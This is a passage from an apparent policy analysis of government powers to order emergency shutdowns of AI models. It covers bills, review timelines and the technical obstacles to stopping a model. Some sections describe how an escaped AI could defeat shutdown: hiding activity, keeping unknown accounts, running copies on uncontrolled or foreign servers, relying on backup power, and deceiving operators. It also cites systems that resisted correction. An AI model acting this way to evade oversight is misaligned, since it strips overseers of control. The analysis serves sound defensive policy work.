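Under the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. Congress, the secretary of homeland security would issue the order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. They could object but not stop the order. The SAFE AI Act would give the decision to the commerce secretary. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, as well as due process for developers.

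In Britain, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down AI systems or whole data centres. The minister would have to identify a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. TechRound reported that 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI backed the amendment. As of May 2026, the government had not accepted it, and amendments without government support seldom pass in the House of Commons.

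California may act before either national legislature. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom's panel, which he released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A judge would have no time to rule before an immediate shutdown. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

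OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a California order could take a model away from users in every other state and from federal agencies. A California statute should require state officials to warn their federal counterparts before signing an order, and should let the developer keep the model running for federal emergency work.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would have the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, prefers a court-enforceable test to voluntary principles but doubts that companies should write the law that binds them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates objected that the draft would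 make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

The advocates have a point about models already in use. The 24-hour court procedure in Dodd-Frank suits a company whose troubles regulators have watched for months, because they can prepare the papers in advance. Officials who have just learned of a jailbreak have nothing ready to file. A judge could still rule within a day or two after the order is issued, and the public would lose little protection.

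Requiring several signatures is another way to restrain one official. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, the government wanted to protect deposits above the normal insurance limit. That required two-thirds majorities of the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, as well as the treasury secretary's agreement after consulting the president. The approvals were in place by Sunday evening. A weekend is fast enough for a decision to extend an AI order but too slow for the initial order, which a single named official should be able to sign.

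Rasser would give the head of the agency a fixed term, so that the commerce secretary could not dismiss that official at will. A fixed term protects an official only as far as courts let Congress limit the president's power of dismissal, so a legislature should not rely on it alone. A useful second protection is to keep orders short and require someone else's agreement to extend them.

### What officials must tell the developer

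Lutnick's letter in June cited a national security concern but gave no specific details, according to an Anthropic statement that Rasser quotes. The AI Kill Switch Act would not have fixed this, because its text does not require the secretary to warn the company or explain the order to it. The secretary must describe the decision to Congress, but the company has only 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and might have to guess what to argue.

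*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes giving developers written notice and a chance to respond. She bases the proposal on how software companies handle security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing the details. Under her plan, the government would disclose a jailbreak to the developer in confidence, set a deadline for a fix, and take stronger action only if the fix failed.

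For ordinary software the deadline is often 90 days, which would be far too long for a flaw that attackers might find on their own. Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but those are the cases in which officials would want to use an emergency power. Even then, they could send the evidence and allow a few hours for a reply. Sobel's amendment takes roughly this approach, with notice to data-centre operators wherever possible.

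### Which measures come first

Rasser sets out a ladder of responses so that officials have something between doing nothing and a shutdown:

| Danger | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on use, narrower access and fuller records |
| A highly dangerous capability with safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions and controlled access until the developer fixes them |
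| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak in June belonged in the top row, and the suspicion about foreign users of Mythos called for narrower access. But officials must choose a row before they know how serious the danger is, and people can disagree about what words like "moderate" mean. Maldonado suggests rating jailbreaks on a common scale, like the public catalogue of known software flaws, so that "severe" would mean the same thing to officials and developers. She would also require the government to show, before it restricts an American closed model, that users could not get the same capability from an open-weight or foreign model.

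That last requirement is too strict for the first hours. Testing a dozen other models takes time, and if most attackers are using one dangerous model, the existence of a second is a weak reason not to act against the first. The requirement makes more sense as a condition for extending an order.

California's proposal has a simpler restraint. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. A developer that restricts the dangerous function on its own would keep control of the repair, and officials would have no reason to issue an order. When an order is needed, the railway order after Lac-Mégantic is a good model because it prohibited one practice and let the trains keep running.

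### When the order lapses

The AI Kill Switch Act contains no expiry date for an order or for the power itself. An order continues until the secretary withdraws it or a court strikes it down. If the developer petitions for reconsideration, the order stays in force, and the petition fails if the secretary has not replied after five days.

Under railway law, by contrast, an order under review ends after 30 days unless the secretary takes responsibility for continuing it. Rasser's stricter version would require independent validation and a written determination within 30 days, and the temporary order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. His rule is better for AI because the developer loses customers every day while officials control the pace of the investigation. But a slow or understaffed agency could accidentally allow a dangerous model's release by missing a deadline, which is another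 reason to fund the testers properly.

Some proposals would limit how long the statute itself lasts. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) wants Congress to build expiry dates, compulsory reviews and ways out into any vetting system for AI, since both the models and the methods of testing them will change. Rasser would also require the agency he proposes to seek reauthorisation. But a fixed expiry date can end the whole power at a bad moment, as may happen with the Defense Production Act on 11 December. Congress could require a review every three years and let the power expire only if Congress has not voted within six months of the review.

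### Who can reverse it

When the FAA suspends an airline's or a pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency before the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA. The Board must answer within five days and can suspend the order. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same two deadlines but sends the petition to the secretary who issued the order, which removes most of the benefit of a challenge.

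The developer also has 60 days from the order to file a challenge in the D.C. Circuit, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges to rule. The same court took 30 days to refuse to temporarily suspend Anthropic's supply-chain designation, and 200 days to rule on the company's challenge to it. A developer with a strong case could therefore lose months of business before it won. Sobel's amendment would allow a challenge in the High Court, where judges can suspend a minister's decision while they hear the case. They normally ask whether the minister acted lawfully and rationally, not whether they would have made the same choice.

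An emergency statute should require a hearing within a day or two of the order and let the judge suspend it if officials lacked reasonable grounds. The judge would need a secure way to see classified evidence and, preferably, a technical adviser who works for neither side.

Under the bill, only the company that receives the order can seek review. In June the only known lawsuit came from a customer, perhaps because Anthropic had to keep dealing with the same officials. Businesses that lose an essential service should be able to go to court too. To avoid thousands of separate cases, the law could send all customer challenges to one court and let it hear a few representative customers.

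### What officials publish

Lutnick's letter reached the public through the press. Months later, in October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government's approach to frontier models was still difficult to examine because it had not released the framework it was applying. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on each order, but it sets no deadline for the report and does not require a public version. Under the Act, freedom of information laws would also not apply to the private information that companies submit.

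Some secrecy is necessary, because describing a jailbreak publicly before the developer has fixed it would show people how to use it. But officials can publish that an order exists, its legal basis, the general kind of danger, the measures and the expiry date without revealing such details. The FAA's grounding order was public the day it was issued. Rasser would require unclassified findings after each review, which would also let later developers see how officials had treated earlier ones.

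### Who pays

A developer that disobeys an order under the AI Kill Switch Act faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Before imposing a penalty, the secretary must give notice, offer a hearing, and consider factors such as the company's good faith and past record. The smallest company the bill covers has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the maximum is about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might decide to disobey and pay it. Tying the maximum to revenue, as the EU's AI Act does, would work better. A clause that lets the attorney general ask a court for relief when a violation seems about to happen is more useful for acting quickly.

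The bill offers no compensation to a developer that obeys an order later shown to be mistaken, and the Constitution probably does not require any. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that Virginia owed nothing for the ornamental cedars it had ordered landowners to cut down because they carried a disease that threatened apple orchards. Requiring compensation might lead officials to ignore a real emergency if they had to find $20 million for every false alarm.

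Customers have a better claim to compensation than developers, because they did not build the model and cannot repair it. Under pesticide law, after the government suspends and then bans a product, it can pay farmers for stock they may no longer use, but it pays the manufacturer only if Congress votes the money. An AI statute could similarly cover the cost to hospitals and small businesses of switching to another model. A reasonable rule for developers would be no compensation for the first 72 hours if officials had reasonable grounds for the order. After that, developers would be compensated if a court found that officials had kept the order in force without the evidence the law requires, which would give officials a financial reason to work quickly.

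### What permits a restart

Maldonado points out that the government never published the conditions Anthropic had met when its models returned. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the next developer in the same position because it sets no test for a restart, though it keeps a restart possible by requiring the developer to preserve the model's weights and records. Sobel's amendment would require data centres to put monitoring and other precautions in place before resuming.

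The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better example. When the agency lifted the grounding in November 2020, it published a list of what each aircraft needed before it could carry passengers, so airlines could tell when they had finished. The list included new flight-control software and a test of the sensors that had given the old software wrong readings. Pilots also needed new training. The FAA had put the main technical changes out for public comment that August.

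The test a developer must pass to restart a model should address the fault that led to the order. If officials acted because of one jailbreak, the developer might have to show that the technique no longer works and that testers given, say, two days cannot revive it with simple changes. The developer should not have to prove that nobody will ever find another jailbreak, since no developer could. The order should include the test from the beginning, and officials should be able to change the test only if they discover a further danger.

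### A 72-hour order from start to finish

Suppose a university laboratory reports that a new jailbreak makes a widely sold model successfully attack hospital networks. The attacks depend on one function, the model's ability to run code on its own. The developer reproduces the result but refuses to restrict the function, arguing that other models can do the same. The commerce secretary signs an order at noon on Monday.

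| When | What happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 6 a.m. | Officials send the developer the laboratory's evidence and ask it to act by noon | They may skip this step only if attacks have begun, and must record why |
| Monday, noon (hour 0) | The secretary signs an order to turn off the function, except for named hospitals and security teams. It states the evidence, the restart test and the expiry time | An order without these contents has no legal force |
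| Monday, 4 p.m. (hour 4) | The developer confirms that it has complied and has told its customers | Officials ask a judge for an injunction |
| Monday, 6 p.m. (hour 6) | Officials publish a short notice and draw an outside team from a list | The developer can ask the court to choose a team |
| Tuesday, noon (hour 24) | A judge hears the developer or an affected customer, if either has asked | The judge suspends the order if officials caused the delay |
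| Wednesday, noon (hour 48) | The outside team reports whether the attack works and whether other models can do it as easily | The team has one more day |
| Thursday, noon (hour 72) | The order continues only if the team has confirmed the danger and the secretary signs an extension | The developer restores the function |
| Day 7 | Testers try the developer's repair. If it passes, the function returns within a day | The developer can ask the judge to lift the order |
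| Day 14 | A judge decides whether the evidence still supports the order | The order lapses |
| Day 30 | Officials publish a full written finding, and the emergency order ends | The order ends anyway |
| Day 90 | An independent auditor reports to Congress on how officials used the power | Officials may not issue further orders until it does, except during an attack |

After the thirtieth day, officials who still wanted a restriction would need an ordinary regulation or a court injunction.

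The 72-hour and 30-day periods come from Rasser, but he would put the three-day review before the temporary order. His sequence gives officials better evidence when they sign, but it leaves the dangerous function available for three more days. The timeline above lets officials act on weaker evidence because the first order is narrow. If only shutting down the whole model would work, the case for reviewing the evidence first would be stronger, unless attacks had already begun.

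The outside team may be unable to reach a conclusion in time. It might reproduce only some of the attacks, or need a piece of hospital equipment that it cannot get before the deadline. If the order lapses whenever there is doubt, a developer gains by being slow to help the team, but if it continues, officials gain by choosing questions that nobody can answer in three days. A judge could allow one further period of 72 hours, limited to the same narrow measure, and should consider who caused the delay. Officials should also be barred from signing a new order on the same evidence, because otherwise they could renew a three-day order indefinitely.

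Finding a suitable team may be harder than meeting the deadlines. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and most of them have worked for a developer or hope to. The list should exclude anyone currently under contract to the developer or a direct competitor. Allied governments' institutes could fill some gaps. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models and has no stake in a dispute between a developer and the White House, though American officials might refuse to show it classified evidence.

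Under this timetable, the June order would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June. If outside testers had confirmed by then that other models found the same flaws, Fable would have returned that evening, about two weeks earlier than it did. Mythos might have stayed restricted for longer, but officials would have had to put their suspicions about its foreign users in writing and show them to a judge.

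## Whether an order to stop can be carried out

The 72-hour timetable assumes that the developer can turn off the dangerous function within four hours. That is realistic for a model on the developer's own servers, since Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline worldwide in under five hours in June. But Anthropic was willing to obey, knew where its models were running and had no reason to think either would resist. If any of these conditions is missing, even a legally sound order may fail to stop the model.

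### Six steps, from monitoring to the power supply

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six steps that people could take against an AI system that has escaped human control. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most damaging step.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the business that deployed it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
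| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its passwords voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the company that rents out the server space | Many companies must act, one missed connection matters, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
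| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments. The firm's monitoring detects nothing wrong. The model's original developer cannot shut the agent down, because the licence gives it no control over the retrained version or the machines running it.

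An emergency law that covered only developers would be of little use here. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems, but this firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. A statute should therefore let officials send an order to whichever company controls the machines.

Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. There is a precedent from April 2011, when a federal judge in Connecticut let the government take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a program that criminals had planted on people's computers to steal banking passwords. The government then sent the infected machines a command to stop the program. Signals from infected computers in the United States fell from about 800,000 to under 100,000 in roughly ten days. But Coreflood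 depended on a few central servers, and investigators had to find them first. Perez notes that harm may continue while investigators identify the threat and work out where to intervene, however fast a judge rules.

The six steps' chances of success are not independent. Colgan and colleagues point out that a system capable of deceiving its operators could cause several steps to fail at once. They also leave out of their analysis agents that can move to new machines faster than officials can find them and issue an order. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work against such agents.

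### Cutting the electricity

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough to stop a dangerous system. It explains that the rules for the power grid do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what is happening inside it. Officials might eventually get a court order, but perhaps too late.

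Governments use their emergency powers over electricity to prevent blackouts. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on backup generators during a heatwave, which freed grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October another emergency order let a power distributor direct large customers to their backup supplies (Combs 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both measures reduce a data centre's use of the grid but keep its computers running, so neither would enforce an order to shut them down.

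Backup power is also the main physical obstacle to carrying out an order to stop. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Many sites store enough diesel for a day or more. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 new projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that will rely mainly on their own power. A small off-grid site in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July.

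An abrupt disconnection could also disrupt the rest of the grid, because supply and demand have to stay in balance. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) cites the loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia as a reason for new reliability rules. An order to cut off a large site would have to give the grid operator time to adjust, unless the danger of leaving the site running was greater than the risk of a blackout.

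An order to cut a data centre's electricity would have to cover the generators, batteries and fuel deliveries as well as the grid connection. Enforcing it would probably require someone to enter the building, and a person who can reach the generators can usually reach the servers. Clear legal authority to enter a data centre and switch off particular machines would therefore be more useful than authority to disconnect it from the grid, and officials could use it without cutting off the building's other customers.

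Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Their finding matters most when a system is moderately dangerous and its address is known. In that case, a utility's lawyers would still ask what law the order was based on.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez studied what happened in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The version he used held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

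Nobody stopped the system in 972 of those incidents, or about 80%. Perez counted only actions that interrupted the harm, not product withdrawals after it was complete. Of the 241 stops, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies or other executive authorities ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Only 32 came from an automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch.

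In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology to do so was missing.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
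| Total | 506 | 126 |

A typical legal gap was that no institution had the job of suspending a risk-scoring program, so American courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions for years despite evidence of racial bias. A typical technical gap was the failure of a Tesla's cameras to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky in a fatal 2016 crash.

The study has serious limits, most of which Perez acknowledges. A catalogue of harms leaves out many successful stops, because a system halted before it hurts anyone rarely makes the news. The 80% figure is therefore probably too high for AI problems in general. The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in about four in five cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about three in five. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed,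 and changed the answer in five.

Legal gaps make up a large share partly because Perez classified deepfakes and similar content as legal problems, although he also recorded that no reliable technology exists to screen them out beforehand. A reader who thinks the technology matters more would count many of those cases as technical gaps instead.

The evidence on autonomous systems is even thinner. In 35 cases, such a system could have been stopped in principle but nobody had the means, and in 30 of those the missing element was technology. Only six of the 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. Only two incidents in the study involved a system that resisted a stop: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic after its developer tried to correct it. The study is good evidence that institutions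 often lack the authority to stop ordinary AI products, but much weaker evidence about an escaped frontier model.

### What existing laws cover

Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have a binding requirement to stop, but some of these would be no use in an emergency. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

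Only three of the seven apply to a system in operation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but the business using the system controls it. A South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, since no particular agency is responsible. Vietnam's law is the most complete. It makes developers and providers respond to a serious incident and lets the authorities require a temporary suspension.

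The survey covers only instruments about AI, so it understates what governments can do. The Commerce Department used export law in June, and aviation law would apply to an AI system in an aircraft. But none of the forty instruments applies to the chips, the power supply or the servers that run an agent's program. Officials would have to act at those points if the developer could not. Perez proposes that every company that controls one of them should have to keep the ability to stop the activity there, and that all of these companies should agree on a joint plan before a system goes into use.

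### Released weights on many machines

To stop a model whose weights are public, officials would have to find other people's copies. That is hard because, as Colgan and colleagues note, running a model takes far less computing capacity than training it. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight, and a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has more than twice that. Officials would therefore be looking for single servers, which many companies and universities own.

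*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting down an AI system as relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. If it has spread widely across personal computers, the paper describes it as uncertain whether a shutdown is technically feasible. The paper lists last resorts for further research, including turning off parts of the electrical grid, which could easily do more damage than the model.

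Hosting sites can at least remove the public copies of a dangerous model's files. A law could set a deadline for this, similar to the existing one for intimate images posted without consent. American platforms must take down those images, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request.

Ordering everyone to delete their copies would add little. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Such a statement may be enough from one company under supervision, but this approach would not work for thousands of unknown people.

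After a model is released, officials will usually achieve more by protecting its likely targets than by ordering a stop. If the model is good at exploiting a particular software flaw, repairing the flaw prevents every copy from exploiting it. Barnett and colleagues also suggest identity checks at cloud and financial companies, and safeguards that stop a failure from spreading through markets or power grids.

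### A model hosted abroad

Who controls the servers matters more than where they are. If an American developer runs its model in a rented data centre in Norway, an order to the developer's head office can end access to that model, as the June order did for users worldwide. If the developer is also foreign, the American government can only restrict the developer's dealings with Americans, ask the other government to act, or try to block the service at the border.

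China's 2023 rules on generative AI provide for blocking, by having officials arrange technical measures against services from outside the mainland that break Chinese law. Blocking protects some domestic users from a harmful chatbot, but it does little to stop people from using a foreign model to attack the country's hospitals, because the model keeps running.

Courts have disagreed about whether an order should apply abroad. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that made Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, but a federal judge in California then blocked its enforcement in the United States. In 2019 the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. A government that wants an emergency order to apply abroad also has to consider whether it would accept a similar order from the Chinese government. It will usually do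 better to ask the host country for help, and to decide in advance whom to ask and what evidence to send.

### A model that hospitals or defenders depend on

Even when officials can stop a model, doing so may be unsafe. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to gradually replace staff, leaving fewer people able to step in. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and warn that fixing problems will cost much more once the models are in place.

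A sudden stop can also be dangerous. Perez compares some AI systems to a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in the right order because an abrupt halt can cause the leak they are trying to prevent. An agent stopped halfway through updating a hospital's medication records may leave them worse than if it had finished.

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting emergency patients, authorising payments or keeping the water running. The American continuity rules he reviewed for these sectors require recovery plans but not the ability to work without AI. His proposal is sensible but would be expensive, because staff need regular practice to keep skills they seldom use. The government agency that orders the stop needs the same ability, because it may use the model too.

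Cyber-defenders are a harder case because falling back on manual work would help them little. A hospital can return to paper for a day, but nobody can search millions of lines of code by hand during an attack. Cyber-defenders therefore need an exemption from the order, under close monitoring, unless the model itself is out of control.

### Measures short of a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a developer to throttle a model by slowing it or limiting how much each customer can use it. Throttling helps when the harm depends on volume, as in an attack on thousands of companies at once. It is much less useful against someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen. Limits should vary by customer, because a uniform cut would slow hospitals as much as attackers.

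The bill also has CISA consider requiring developers to prepare to switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Anthropic already did something similar with Fable, whose safeguards sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. An earlier version is a good substitute if the danger comes from a new ability, but it may be no safer if the problem is a jailbreak that works on both versions. The developer also has to keep the older version ready to run, and customers have to check that their software works with it.

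Critical users need warning before a model is stopped, even if only an hour. Officials could keep a confidential list of the hospitals, utilities and security teams that depend on each major model, and contact them through a channel that does not rely on that model. Notifying more people helps them prepare but also makes it more likely that attackers hear about the order. If an attack is under way, officials may have to send the notice at the same time as the order.

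Finally, cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need, and it does not recall messages or reverse payments that an agent has already sent. The bill would make developers keep weights and operating records, and Perez would have institutions store copies of essential records where no agent can change them. He would also require a delay before some risky actions become final, so that a bank, for example, could hold a large transfer long enough for a person to cancel it.

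### What has to exist before a crisis

The safety policies that Perez reviewed from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI deal mainly with delaying development or release, and none provides for halting a model already in use. The June withdrawal showed that Anthropic can halt one, but one success with a cooperative developer is little evidence about other developers, or about a model that runs on several companies' servers. An agency should require each developer to demonstrate a shutdown on a test copy, record how long it takes, and confirm that nothing is still running.

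The government and the developer also need named contacts, with deputies, who can be reached at any hour. The developer must be able to check that an order is real, because otherwise a criminal could take a model offline by impersonating a government official. As a simple start, the developer could call back on a number agreed in advance.

Drills would show whether any of this works. North American utilities have rehearsed their response to attacks on the power grid together every two years since 2011. A comparable AI exercise could begin with an unannounced call on a Sunday and follow a stop order from the developer to a cloud provider, a foreign data centre and a hospital that has to switch to its fallback. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends scenario exercises for decision-makers too, since the people who sign an order need practice as much as the engineers do.

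Some technology that would help enforce an order to stop does not exist yet. Barnett and colleagues see no technical barrier to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or applying controls there, but they give low readiness ratings to controls built into chips and to models that cannot be retrained for dangerous purposes. They describe the ratings as preliminary, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. The ratings cover only technology, so a measure with no technical barrier may still face strong political opposition. A statute should rely on inspections and operators' existing controls rather than on chips with built-in controls, which have not been made yet.

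Agreements between states take longest. Chatham House recommends drafting them in advance, with the main obligations settled and separate parts that governments can adapt to a particular crisis. It cites a proposal to phase down certain greenhouse gases, which the United States and others had drafted years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. A closer parallel is the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. They could act that quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines.

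A modest draft agreement on AI could commit each government to name a contact, answer urgent requests within hours, preserve evidence, and either stop a dangerous system on its territory or explain why it will not. Chatham House thinks binding global rules are decades away at best, and suggests starting with joint response teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes. Allies could make quick progress on models hosted in one another's data centres. They would still need a way to contact the Chinese government, because Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open-weight models and a dangerous system could be running in a Chinese data centre.

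Voluntary cooperation can achieve a good deal in the meantime. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading worldwide in November 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But a participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".
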